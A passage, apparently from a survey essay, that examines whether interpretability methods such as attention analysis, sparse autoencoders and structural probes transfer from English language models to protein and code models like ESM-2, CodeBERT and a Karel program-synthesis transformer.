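If naturalness were necessary for these methods to work, they should fail on data that nobody wrote. Proteins are a good test because evolution produced their sequences without any author or reader. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) extended attention analysis to transformers trained on these strings and described interpretability research on language transformers as "directly comparable".

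In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) did the same with sparse autoencoders. They used a small version of ESM-2, a protein model with six layers, and expanded the 320 values in each hidden state into 10,240 features. They then compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a protein database, such as binding sites and structural patterns. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a biological concept, compared with at most 46 of the original neurons. The features covered up to 143 concepts, while the neurons covered 15.

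As a control, Simon and Zou also shuffled the model's weights, which preserves the architecture but destroys what the model learned. Hundreds of features still tracked individual amino acids, but none matched a biological concept. So most of what the autoencoders found in the real model came from its training.

Simon and Zou ran a causal test using a pattern from collagen-like proteins, in which the amino acid glycine appears at every third position. They took three features that respond to this pattern, increased their values at one glycine, and hid the amino acid three positions later. The model then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. Features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where they were changed. Simon and Zou chose this example because its effect is easy to measure, and they say steering more complex biological properties remains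 difficult.

A defender of the naturalness argument could fairly point out that protein sequences have regularities, and that the shuffled model suggests a network has to learn some regularities before the methods can find anything interesting. But the regularities in proteins come from evolution and chemistry. If these are enough, the methods don't need data that comes from human communication or resembles English.

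### The argument from shared architecture

A rival justification is that code models and models of English are the same kind of neural network. Saad and Sharma note that CodeBERT has the same architecture as RoBERTa, a model of English, and also learned by predicting hidden tokens. The correction they borrowed accounts for the size of the vectors that attention weights multiply. It follows from the algebra of attention, so it applies to any transformer, whether its tokens stand for English words, Java identifiers or amino acids.

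This is a better explanation than naturalness for why the methods can run on code. Sparse autoencoders do not even require a transformer, only a collection of vectors. O'Neill and colleagues list applications to genomes, X-ray images and brain recordings.

But shared architecture doesn't guarantee that a method will find the same things in two models, or find anything at all. The shuffled protein model had the same architecture as the real one and yielded no biological concepts. Training can also differ between models with similar architectures. Saad and Sharma point out that GraphCodeBERT receives data flow as part of its input and CodeT5 learns to identify and restore the names in a program. Either difference could change how attention behaves.

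The argument is stronger for today's general-purpose models because they process English and code with the same weights. Vasson and colleagues show one feature in a Gemma model that responds both to code that keeps track of a minimum and to a sentence about finding "the lowest fares". They chose the example as an illustration and caution that it does not establish that the feature is specific to the variable's role. Sharing weights makes it possible for a model to use the same features for English and code, but a large model also has room for features it uses only for code.

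### Models of a corpus

In *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, Veres (2022) argues from the success of language models on code that success at producing a language can't show that the language has no grammar. Some researchers had taken the success of neural networks as evidence that human language doesn't rest on grammatical rules. If success on language tasks did make neural networks a good theory of language without rules, they would also be a good theory of programming languages without rules, since the same kind of network writes code with few syntax errors. That conclusion is absurd, because the designers of a programming language define its syntax by a formal grammar.

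Veres proposes calling language models "corpus models" because they capture the character of their training text. He points out that developers choose what goes into a corpus, often filtering web pages by comparing them with Wikipedia, so the corpus is not a neutral sample of English.

Veres's position partly supports the naturalness argument. He thinks the simplest hypothesis is that models handle language and code through the same mechanisms, which is close to the argument's unstated premise about similar computation. He cites a study in which networks trained on an artificial language of arithmetic expressions encoded its structure much as networks encode the structure of natural language. But simplicity is only a reason to prefer a hypothesis until someone tests it. Veres also assumes, without showing it, that the models have not learned the grammar of the programming language, and interpretability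 methods are among the few ways to check this.

His view also limits what we could conclude from a successful transfer. If a probe recovers syntax trees from a model's hidden states, the result describes a model trained on particular programs. It does not show that the model has Python's grammar, or that Python and English are alike.

### A reason to try a method

The naturalness argument seems much stronger as a reason to try a method than as a prediction that it will work. Its proponents mostly use it as a reason to try one. Saad and Sharma write that techniques "may" lend insight, and Buratti and colleagues write that transfer "may be possible". *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), which discusses naturalness and borrows the logic of its experiments from research on language, explicitly limits its claims to the tasks, models and program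 changes it tests.

Naturalness also helps explain why code models and models of English share an architecture. Code was predictable enough for language models to be useful, which encouraged researchers to adapt successive kinds of language model to it, including transformers. The two justifications are therefore less opposed than they look, because without some regularity in code there would be no successful code models to interpret.

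Still, a reason to try a method is only weak support for its results. The argument from naturalness doesn't help anyone choose between probing and activation patching, or predict which findings will carry over. If a method fails on code, the argument still holds, because its conclusion is only that the method was worth trying. Evidence that a method carries over has to come from applying it to code.

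### Three questions for each attempt

The gaps in the argument suggest three questions for judging an attempt to apply an interpretability method to code, though these questions are not an established standard in the field.

1. What did the researchers have to change for the method to run on code?
2. Did the finding match the one for natural language?
3. Does a controlled or causal test support the explanation?

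Asking what had to change shows how far a method depends on the data it was made for. Sometimes the original version fails, as an entropy-based measure for finding language-specific neurons did on programming languages. In other cases, the scoring changes. Simon and Zou had a feature that marked two positions in a type of protein region hundreds of amino acids long. By the usual count, it found only 1.1% of what it should have. When they counted regions instead of single amino acids, the figure rose to 100%. Such a change can be reasonable, but the resulting score is not directly comparable with one for English.

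An interpretability method can work on code without producing the same findings as it does on natural language. For example, the search for a hub among programming languages ran on code but gave a different answer. Such a result counts against the premise that models process code and natural language similarly, but it may be more informative than a matching one for anyone who wants to understand code models.

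The study of variable roles by Vasson and colleagues shows how much a controlled or causal test can matter. Their probes recovered roles well, even after the researchers gave the variables neutral names. The researchers then tried to control the roles by steering the models as the models wrote programs. This often changed the variables' roles but frequently broke the programs. When the researchers counted only changes in programs that passed their tests, steering with the role features had no clear overall advantage over steering in random directions.

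## Attention analysis applied to CodeBERT

Attention analysis of code models grew out of work on BERT, an English transformer that learned largely by filling in hidden words. Researchers first looked only at BERT's attention weights, then also measured the vectors that the weights multiply. Studies of code followed the same two stages a few years later, and Saad and Sharma's work on CodeBERT belongs to the second.

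### What BERT attends to in English

BERT's input includes two kinds of token that are not part of the text, a classification marker at the start and a separator marker after each passage. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran 1,000 extracts from Wikipedia through BERT and recorded the attention weights of its 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Some heads followed very simple rules. On average, four heads gave more than half of their weight to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next token.

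More surprisingly, over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator markers. A typical extract of 128 tokens contains only two of them, so an even spread would have given them about 1/64. Clark and colleagues suspected that a head attends to a separator when its function doesn't apply. For example, in a head that links direct objects to their verbs, most words that aren't nouns attend to the separator. To test this idea, they calculated how strongly a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's predictions. From layer 5 onwards, changes in the attention to separators had very little effect. The markers also don't seem to collect information about the whole passage for other heads to use, since that would require them to attend widely, and they put over 90% of their attention on themselves and each other.

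"What Does BERT Look At?" tested whether BERT's attention heads track grammar. It treated the word a head attends to most as the head's guess and compared the accuracy of these guesses with that of a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. One head matched words such as "the" to their nouns 94% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such rule. Another matched direct objects to their verbs 87% of the time, compared with 40%. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4% and the rule 70.2%, so even a score of 70% can be little evidence that a head tracks grammar. No single head did well across all grammatical relations. The best got 34.5% of them right, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word.

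### Splitting attention into weight and vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used a short piece of algebra to separate the effect of an attention weight from that of the vector it multiplies. For each token j, a head first turns the token's hidden state xⱼ into another vector, using a matrix W_V and a vector b_V that the model has learned. It adds these vectors up in proportion to the attention weights αᵢⱼ that position i gives them, and multiplies the sum by a second learned matrix, W_O:

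yᵢ = (Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · (xⱼW_V + b_V)) · W_O

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding, so one can move W_O inside the sum:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V) · W_O

The head's output is a sum of contributions, one from each token, and each contribution is a weight α times a transformed vector f(x). Kobayashi and colleagues measure the size of a contribution by its norm, or length, ‖αf(x)‖. Since α is positive, this equals α · ‖f(x)‖.

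Suppose that a head gives a separator marker a weight of 0.6 and the identifier `count` a weight of 0.1. If the marker's transformed vector has a norm of 0.1 and that of `count` has a norm of 2, the contributions are:

separator marker: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

`count`: 0.1 × 2 = 0.2

So `count` contributes over three times as much as the marker, although its weight is only a sixth as large. An analysis of the weights alone would wrongly rank the marker above `count`.

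This is roughly what happens in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues reused the Wikipedia data of Clark and colleagues and found the same large weights on the separators, but the separators contributed little. The larger the weight on a separator, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). Ordinary words showed almost no such relationship (−0.06). This explains how a head can put most of its weight on a separator and still get almost nothing from it, and it supports the idea that heads put unneeded attention on separators. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, while its weights barely depended on how common a word was.

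They then tested the new measure on a system that translates German into English. They used the attention between words to guess which German word each English word came from, and compared the guesses with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with the attention weights alone and 25.0% with the norms.

The norm also has limits. Contributions are vectors, so two large ones that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them. Later layers may also not use a large contribution, just as they may not use information that a probe can extract.

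### Attention weights on code

Sharma and Fard (2022), in *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, applied Clark and colleagues' analysis to Java. They could not find a BERT model trained only on code, so they trained one on about 165,000 samples of Java without comments. It had the same architecture and training tasks as the English BERT, which makes the comparison between the two models unusually direct.

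As in models of English, the heads attended mostly to nearby tokens, and many duplicated one another. Sharma and Fard concluded that such surface patterns depend more on the architecture than on the language. The exception was the marker tokens, which received average weights of at most 0.10, compared with up to 0.6 in English. Identifiers received the most attention in every layer but the last, at 30 to 45%, followed by punctuation such as brackets and semicolons. Data types such as `int` received the least, which surprised the researchers because Java programs depend on types being correct.

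The share of attention that goes to identifiers is less striking given how many of them there are. In the short counting function, 9 of the 26 words and symbols are identifiers, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give them 35%. Sharma and Fard also suggest that identifiers and punctuation may get so much attention because they are so common.

Sharma and Fard also tried to use this finding to help a classifier decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing. Such a classifier usually uses only the hidden state of the classification marker. When they gave it a weighted sum of the identifiers' hidden states instead, CodeBERT's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) rose from 0.63 to 0.76. The identifiers clearly hold useful information, but other tokens may be just as useful. The classifier now had access to many tokens instead of one, and they did not try a sum over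 all tokens or over the punctuation.

Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, asked whether attention follows the abstract syntax tree. They studied CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on Python, Java and PHP, and measured what share of a head's strong weights connect tokens with the same parent in the tree:

agreement = Σ [αᵢⱼ > θ] · g(i, j) / Σ [αᵢⱼ > θ]

Here [αᵢⱼ > θ] is 1 if the weight exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, g(i, j) is 1 if the two tokens share a parent, and the sums cover all pairs of tokens in all programs. If a head has 1,000 weights above the threshold and 600 of them connect tokens with the same parent, its agreement is 60%. Wan and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3, following the protein study *BERTology Meets Biology*.

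The best head in CodeBERT reached 67% and the best in GraphCodeBERT 59%, both in the last two layers. As precautions, Wan and colleagues left out the marker tokens, pairs of neighbouring tokens, and any head with fewer than 100 strong weights. They also measured how much each head's weights vary between programs, because a head that always attends to the next token does so whatever the program contains. They found that the attention of CodeBERT's best head depended on the content.

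In another experiment, they built whole trees from attention without any training. They cut each program where the attention of two neighbouring tokens differed most, then cut each part the same way until only single tokens remained. They scored the results against the real trees from 0 to 100. CodeBERT scored 45 and GraphCodeBERT 51, compared with 26 for a simple rule that always branches to the right. The models' scores are the best from many combinations of layer, head and distance measure, so they somewhat overstate how well the models do, but the margin over the rule is large.

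### Norms in CodeBERT

Saad and Sharma applied Kobayashi and colleagues' decomposition to 5,000 snippets of Java and 5,000 of Python, each shorter than 512 tokens. They first compared average weights with average norms for different kinds of token. As in English, the marker tokens had the highest weights. The start marker dominated in layers 2 to 4, and some of its attention shifted to the separator in layers 5 to 7. By norm, however, both markers contributed less than identifiers and special symbols. The pattern was similar in both programming languages, and the weights and norms of the marker tokens often offset each other, as they had in BERT.

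They then calculated the agreement with the syntax tree for the Python snippets, once with the weights and once with the norms, which they rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They used the threshold of 0.3 for both. The table shows the best head's agreement for the layers whose figures they discuss.

| Layer | Weights alone | Norms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 34.0% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 76.7% |
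| 5 | 34.7% | 63.9% |
| 7 | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| 10, as first given | 57.0% | 59.5% |
| 10, as given again | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| 12 | 37.4% | 48.1% |

In layer 1, the agreement was 2.6 times as high with norms as with weights. Saad and Sharma conclude that norms generally capture the syntax of code better, and from earlier layers on.

Layer 10 appears twice, once as an example of norms doing better and once as an example of weights doing better. One of the pairs may belong to layer 11, where Wan and colleagues found a similar 67% with weights. Both differences are small, so the mistake does not affect the main conclusion.

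The shared threshold is a bigger problem because it means different things for the two measures. A token's attention weights add up to 1, so at most three of them can exceed 0.3. Norms have no fixed total, and after rescaling, a norm of 0.3 is about 30% of the largest norm in the map. If a few norms are very large, almost all the others could fall below the threshold. If the norms are more even, many pairs could exceed it for a single token. The two percentages may therefore be based on very different numbers of pairs. Taking the same number of top pairs from each map would have been a fairer test. Saad and Sharma also do not mention a minimum number of strong pairs per head, so a high score could be based on only a few pairs.

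They also do not report a baseline or say whether they excluded neighbouring tokens, as Wan and colleagues did. If the counting function's syntax tree keeps every keyword and symbol as a leaf, 15 of its 25 pairs of neighbouring tokens share a parent, such as `return` and `count` in the last line. A head that always attends to the next token would therefore score 60% on this function without responding to syntax. Only 13 of the 300 other pairs share a parent, or about 4%, but a head that always attends to the token two places ahead would still score 29%.

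These numbers come from one tiny function, and real code will differ. But they suggest that Wan and colleagues' 67% is well above what a simple rule could achieve, while some of the scores for norms might not be. The large gains in the first two layers are especially suspect, because Clark and colleagues found most of BERT's next-token heads in its first three layers, and Wan and colleagues show one in layer 2 of CodeBERT. Saad and Sharma may have kept the exclusion of neighbours without mentioning it, in which case 83.4% would be a remarkable result.

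The marker tokens could also explain part of the gain. They are not in the syntax tree, so every strong weight on a marker counts as a disagreement unless the researcher removes the markers first. Norms are small for markers, which would drop many of these pairs from the calculation. Saad and Sharma do not say whether they removed the markers. If they did not, norms could score higher by filtering out the markers, even if norms were no better than weights at relating pieces of code to each other.

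### Comparisons with programmers' attention

Other researchers have compared a model's attention with people's instead of with a syntax tree. In *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022) recorded the eye movements of 25 developers as they answered questions about code, such as what a function returns or whether two threads could block each other. They gave the same questions to the text-generating models CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J. The attention of CodeGen, the largest, correlated most closely with where the developers looked, but the correlation was only 0.23, which means one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

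Paltenghi and colleagues also tried to predict which line a developer would look at next. Their best way of processing CodeGen's attention was right 47% of the time, compared with 42.3% for a prediction based on what other developers had done. This could be useful in a programming tool, but it is weaker evidence that the model and the developers read code alike, because the researchers chose the method from ten candidates for how well it matched the developers. The models could also attend only to earlier tokens, while a developer can look ahead to see how a function ends.

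Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, studied attention to the task description rather than to existing code. Two programmers marked the important words in the English descriptions of 1,138 Python tasks, about 7 words out of 30 in each. Kou and colleagues then used 12 methods to estimate which words mattered to six models, including GPT-4, during code generation. Some methods used attention weights, and others changed the description and checked how the output changed. With every method, the words that mattered to the models differed consistently from those the programmers marked. Methods that changed the description came closest overall, and the 22 programmers in a user study often preferred them. These are also the only methods in the study that work on GPT-4, whose attention weights are not public.

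Agreement with programmers is a questionable standard for an interpretability method. If a model solves a task differently from programmers, an accurate account of its attention should not match their choices. A method could also match their choices closely and still misdescribe the model. Such comparisons are more useful for judging whether models work like programmers, and the evidence so far suggests that the resemblance is weak.

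### What changed, what matched and what remains untested

The equations for splitting attention into weights and vectors needed no change for code, but researchers had to change what counts as a correct answer. Linguists can describe an English sentence by linking each word to another, such as an object to its verb, and researchers can check whether an attention head's connections match these links. A syntax tree for code doesn't link tokens directly to each other, because its inner nodes are constructs such as "assignment" or "loop" and only its leaves are tokens. Wan and colleagues therefore treated two tokens as linked if they shared a parent. This criterion is narrow, because it excludes other meaningful relationships such as data flow. If a head connected the last `count` in the counting function to the place where the program set its value, each such connection would lower its agreement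 score.

Only about 8% of the words in the English data were split into several tokens, but splitting is common in code because of compound names. When a word attended to a split word, Clark and colleagues added up the weights on its parts, while Saad and Sharma averaged them. If a name has three parts, each with a weight of 0.2, the sum is 0.6 and the average is 0.2, so only the sum passes the threshold of 0.3. Averaging therefore makes strong attention to long names easier to miss.

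Saad and Sharma's main finding about marker tokens is that, as in English, they get large weights but contribute little. Sharma and Fard, however, found small weights on the markers. Part of the difference may arise because Sharma and Fard divided the attention to a marker by the number of times it occurs, while Clark and colleagues counted all separators together. With two separators per input, dividing would halve the figure, which is not enough to bring 0.6 down to 0.10. The training data also differ, since CodeBERT learned from six programming languages paired with English descriptions and Sharma and Fard's model learned only from Java. The Java model may also have relied less on the markers because code has so much punctuation. English BERT gives large weights and short vectors to commas and full stops as well, so semicolons and brackets could serve the same purpose in Java. Measuring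 the vector norms in Sharma and Fard's model would test this.

There is much less evidence about what attention does in models of code than in models of English. Clark and colleagues estimated how changes in attention to the separators would affect BERT's predictions. Sharma and Fard, Wan and colleagues, and Saad and Sharma measured attention in code models but did not test the effect of changing it. Wan and colleagues suggest that one could remove the heads that respond only to position without harming the results, but did not try it.

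Gesi and Ahmed (2024), in *Beyond Self-learned Attention*, came closer to an intervention. They found that models fine-tuned on code tasks gave more attention to identifiers and certain parts of the syntax tree, such as method signatures, when their predictions were correct. They then fine-tuned the models again while pushing attention heads towards such tokens, and performance improved by up to 3.25%. This suggests that attention to these tokens can help, but fine-tuning also changes the rest of the network, so the improvement doesn't show that the original models relied on this attention. A more direct test would switch off the heads with the highest agreement in CodeBERT and check whether this makes it worse at filling in tokens that depend on the syntax than switching off the same number of other heads does.

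## Probes for syntax and program behaviour

An attention weight shows how strongly a head draws on a token, but not what information the token supplies. Researchers use probes to look for that information in the hidden states. With English, they have mostly probed for grammar. They can probe code for grammar too, and also for what a program does when it runs, which a computer can record exactly.

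### Reading a tree from distances

Linguists often describe a sentence with a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether a model's hidden states contain this whole tree. They relied on the fact that the distances between words determine the tree. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so joining every pair at distance 1 gives the tree.

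Their hypothesis is that some part of the hidden states encodes these distances. To find that part, the probe multiplies each hidden state h by a matrix B, which is the same for every sentence, and measures the squared distance between the results:

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B, but not the language model, to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances d_T. For a sentence of n words, the error to minimise is

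(1/n²) · Σ |d_T(wᵢ, wⱼ) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)²|

where the sum covers all pairs of words.

Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The chef was out of food, even though the words "the store was out of food" appear in sequence. In the tree, "chef" is therefore one link from "was", while "store" is four links from "was" and three from "chef". Suppose each hidden state has only three numbers: (0, 0, 4) for "chef", (0, 1.7, 4) for "store" and (1, 0, 0) for "was". The third number might mark nouns. If B drops the third number and keeps the other two, the squared distances change as follows.

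| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| chef, was | 1 | 17.0 | 1.0 |
| chef, store | 3 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| store, was | 4 | 19.9 | 3.9 |

Before the transformation, "chef" is closest to "store", the other noun. Afterwards, the distances nearly match the tree. (Real hidden states have hundreds of numbers, and B can mix them as well as drop them.)

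Hewitt and Manning trained the probe on sentences from the Penn Treebank, then linked the words of new sentences into trees with the smallest total distance. With the best layer of a large version of BERT, 82.5% of the links were correct, compared with 48.9% when each word was linked to the next. They also tested ELMo, an older English model. Its word vectors gave 26.8% before the model had added any context, 59.8% after a layer with random weights, and 77.0% after a trained layer. So the probe needs more than arbitrary vectors to build accurate trees, although even a random layer helps considerably. The scores stopped improving once the transformed vectors had 64 to 128 numbers, compared with 768 or 1,024 in the hidden states.

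As *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out, these distances show neither which of two linked words depends on the other nor the type of relation. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second probe, in which the length of the transformed vector gives a word's depth in the tree. It found the word at the top of the tree in about 90% of sentences. Researchers still use distance probes. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) fits a separate one at each point in the residual stream and adapts the method to tokenizers other than BERT's.

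### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised control tasks to measure how much of a probe's success could come from the probe itself. For each distinct word, they drew a random label from the labels of the real task and used it wherever the word occurred. In the control task for parts of speech, for example, "chef" might count as a past-tense verb in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The measure is

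selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on the hidden states of ELMo's first layer correctly predicted 97.2% of part-of-speech labels and 71.2% of the random labels. The difference between the two, 26.0 points, is the probe's selectivity. A more powerful probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Because this probe could memorise almost any labels, its accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 and hardly affected that accuracy.

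Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy may be higher only because words are easier to recognise there.

Control tasks have become common, and *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) uses a version with randomly shuffled labels for its probes of program properties. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), however, objects that control tasks bear little resemblance to natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label.

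*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where a control task was misleading. The paper's method scored 74.5% on the task, which would have made it the least selective method in the study, but the other tests suggested the opposite. The task's random labels depend only on which word is being labelled, and hidden states contain that information, so high accuracy doesn't have to come from the probe alone.

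With code, memorisation also works on the real task. The word `for` is always a keyword in Python, so a probe could label it correctly without any context. Another important baseline is therefore the vector for each token before the model's layers process it. If a probe does as well with these vectors as with the layers' output, the layers have added nothing useful for the task.

### Adapting the structural probe to code

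A probe can measure distances between the nodes of a dependency tree because every node is a word with a hidden state. It can't do this for the inner nodes of an abstract syntax tree, which are not tokens and have no hidden states. *AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022) solved this by describing the tree through its tokens, using a technique from work on dividing English sentences into nested phrases.

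For example, given the expression `count + 1 > n`, the method first adds nodes to the syntax tree so that every branch splits in two. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, it then records the height and label of the smallest subtree that contains both.

| Neighbouring tokens | Height | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `count` and `+` | 2 | addition |
| `+` and `1` | 1 | none (extra node) |
| `1` and `>` | 3 | comparison |
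| `>` and `n` | 1 | none (extra node) |

To rebuild the tree, one cuts the expression at the greatest height, between `1` and `>`, and then cuts each part in the same way. Another list holds the labels of inner nodes that contain a single token, such as a `break` statement. Only the order of the heights matters, so the probe has to rank the distances between neighbouring tokens, whereas Hewitt and Manning's probe had to match a number for every pair of words.

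Hernández López and colleagues also restricted the matrix B. In the English probe, B could stretch the hidden states in any direction. In theirs, a penalty during training pushes B towards an orthogonal projection, which keeps some directions unchanged and discards the others:

B · Bᵀ = I

Here I is the identity matrix. The directions that B keeps form what they call the syntactic subspace, S. Each hidden state is the sum of a part inside S and a part outside it:

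h = P_S(h) + P_S⊥(h)

The distance between two neighbouring tokens in S gives their place in the ranking, and the difference between their vectors gives the label. This makes the claim about the model more specific, because the information has to lie in certain directions that the probe can't amplify.

They trained the probe on 20,000 snippets in each of three languages and tested it on 4,000 more. The score is F1, which balances the share of the tree's inner nodes that the probe finds against the share of its answers that are correct. A node counts as correct only if its label, first token and last token are all right. The table shows the scores for each model's best layer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

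| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT before its first layer | 35.7 | 36.6 | 45.9 |
| CodeBERT with random layers | 37.1 | 36.4 | 46.9 |
| CodeBERT | 75.1 | 71.9 | 81.3 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 75.5 | 72.0 | 82.2 |
| CodeT5 | 70.2 | 67.1 | 77.9 |
| CodeBERTa (six layers) | 66.8 | 64.6 | 78.5 |
| RoBERTa (trained on English) | 68.4 | 65.8 | 76.5 |

The trained models scored far above both baselines, so neither memorising tokens nor mixing them at random can account for the results. Scores peaked in the middle layers, at layer 4 or 5 of 12 for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT and between layers 6 and 8 for CodeT5. This agrees with the finding that BERT encodes English syntax mostly in its middle layers.

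RoBERTa's result is the most surprising. Hernández López and colleagues list only books and Wikipedia as its training text, yet it did better than CodeBERTa on Python and JavaScript. In all three languages, it achieved more than four fifths of CodeBERT's improvement over the random layers. One explanation is that a model trained on English learns general ways of grouping nearby tokens that also work on code. That would support the idea that models process English and code similarly. But it also makes a good probe score weak evidence that a model has learned the grammar of a programming language. The hidden states may only need to hold enough information about the surrounding tokens for the probe to work out the grouping.

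The best size for the subspace was between 64 and 128 dimensions out of 768, again the same range as for English. This agreement is only weak evidence of a similarity, because the study tried only powers of two and the best size depends partly on the design of the probe. Larger subspaces brought no further gain in English, but they lowered the code probe's score. Hernández López and colleagues explain that a projection of nearly full size has to include information unrelated to syntax and cannot scale that information down.

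They did not test whether the models use the subspace. One could remove it from CodeBERT's hidden states and check whether the model becomes worse at filling in tokens that depend on syntax. The finding matches the English one in its layers and approximate size, but without such a test it shows only what a probe can recover.

### Data flow and control flow

Other researchers have used simpler tasks to probe for many properties of code. Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, used four tasks. According to Hernández López and colleagues, these probes could predict a snippet's length and its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code*, added more models and tasks, including predicting a token's depth in the syntax tree and the paths between nodes.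 According to *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), they also went beyond syntax, probing for information about identifiers and whether two pieces of code are equivalent.

Success on one of these tasks can have a simple explanation. Longer programs tend to have more paths through them, for example, so a probe could predict complexity fairly well from length alone.

In *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested more specific relationships in seven models, including the larger StarCoder and CodeLlama. For syntax, their probes had to identify which tokens belong together in the syntax tree and what role each token has. For what they call semantics, they used graphs of control flow, data dependencies (which lines a value comes from) and control dependencies (which tests decide whether a line runs).

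The models did better on syntax than on semantics, and they found control flow graphs harder than data or control dependency graphs. CodeT5 and CodeBERT captured both kinds of dependency well, and UnixCoder less well. The larger models had no great advantage over the smaller ones. They were worse than the smaller ones at labelling the roles of tokens, although this may only mean that the information is harder for a probe to read in larger models.

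The difference between the syntax and semantics scores fits the naturalness argument, since ordinary text has only weak analogues of data flow and control flow. But the scores come from different tasks, and one task can be harder than another for reasons unrelated to the model. Success on data dependency also does not necessarily mean that a model tracks values. In the counting function, most data dependencies connect two occurrences of the same name, so a probe could find many of them by matching names.

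Ma and colleagues also criticise the assumption in earlier syntax probes that tokens close together in the tree have similar hidden states. In one of their examples, a variable `a` is two links from `b` and four from another occurrence of `a`, but its hidden state in CodeBERT is closer to that of the other `a` (a distance of 66, compared with 85 for `b`). However, they measured distances between the raw hidden states, whereas a structural probe measures them after the transformation. In the chef example too, the raw distances contradicted the tree until B removed the unrelated information. Their more basic objection, that tokens separated by few links need not be closely related in syntax, is stronger, though it applies less to the probe of Hernández López and colleagues, which ranks the heights of subtrees instead of counting links.

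Studies disagree about which layers contain syntax, probably because they test different things. Ma and colleagues found that relationships between tokens were easiest to read from shallow layers, and the roles of tokens from deep ones. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models*, found token types in the lower layers, syntax in the middle ones, and information about meaning throughout the model. Their syntax probe classified whether a piece of code matched a syntax tree with names and values removed, and their meaning probe identified different solutions to the same programming problem. Such solutions behave the same way when run, but they may also share constants and similar names, so identifying them may not require information about the program's behaviour.

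All of these graphs and trees come from analysing a program's text. To find out whether a model represents what the program does, researchers need to compare the model's hidden states with an actual run of the program.

### Probing for the state of a running program

When a program runs, each step changes its state, such as the values of its variables. A trace is the record of these states. For example, if the counting function receives the list 3, −1, −2, `count` starts at 0, becomes 1 after the first number, and stays there. A computer can produce a trace for any program that runs, without human labelling, but there is no comparable procedure for determining the meaning of a sentence.

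In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) used traces to test the hypothesis that models trained only to predict tokens do not represent what programs mean. They chose Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Their version had five operations (move, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up) and no loops, conditions or variables.

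The training text contained 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 operations, each preceded by five 8 × 8 input grids and the grids that the program produced from them. It never included the intermediate states. A transformer with 350 million parameters learned from this text alone. Given five new pairs of input and output grids, it wrote a program that produced all five outputs 92.4% of the time.

Jin and Rinard ran each program one operation at a time as the model wrote it, and recorded the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. They trained probes to predict these three facts from the model's hidden states, averaged over all layers, and scored each probe with a type of average over the three facts. By the end of training, a linear probe scored 63.2%, a network with one hidden layer 79.1%, and one with two hidden layers 82.3%.

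In the second half of training, the probes' scores rose almost in step with the share of the model's programs that were correct. About 10% were correct at the halfway point. The model then learned to write more varied programs, but only about 25% were correct at the three-quarter mark. Most of the improvement came in the final quarter. Jin and Rinard describe these stages as the model learning syntax first and semantics later.

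The probes could also predict states that the program had not yet reached. Two operations ahead, the most powerful probe scored 77.3%, slightly above the 75.6% scored by a baseline that is given the true current state and predicts no change. One operation ahead, the baseline scored higher. The baseline has the advantage of starting from 100% accuracy, but its score fell by 24 points over two operations, while the probe's fell by 5. This difference suggests that the hidden states contain some information about what the model will write next.

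### Changing what the operations mean

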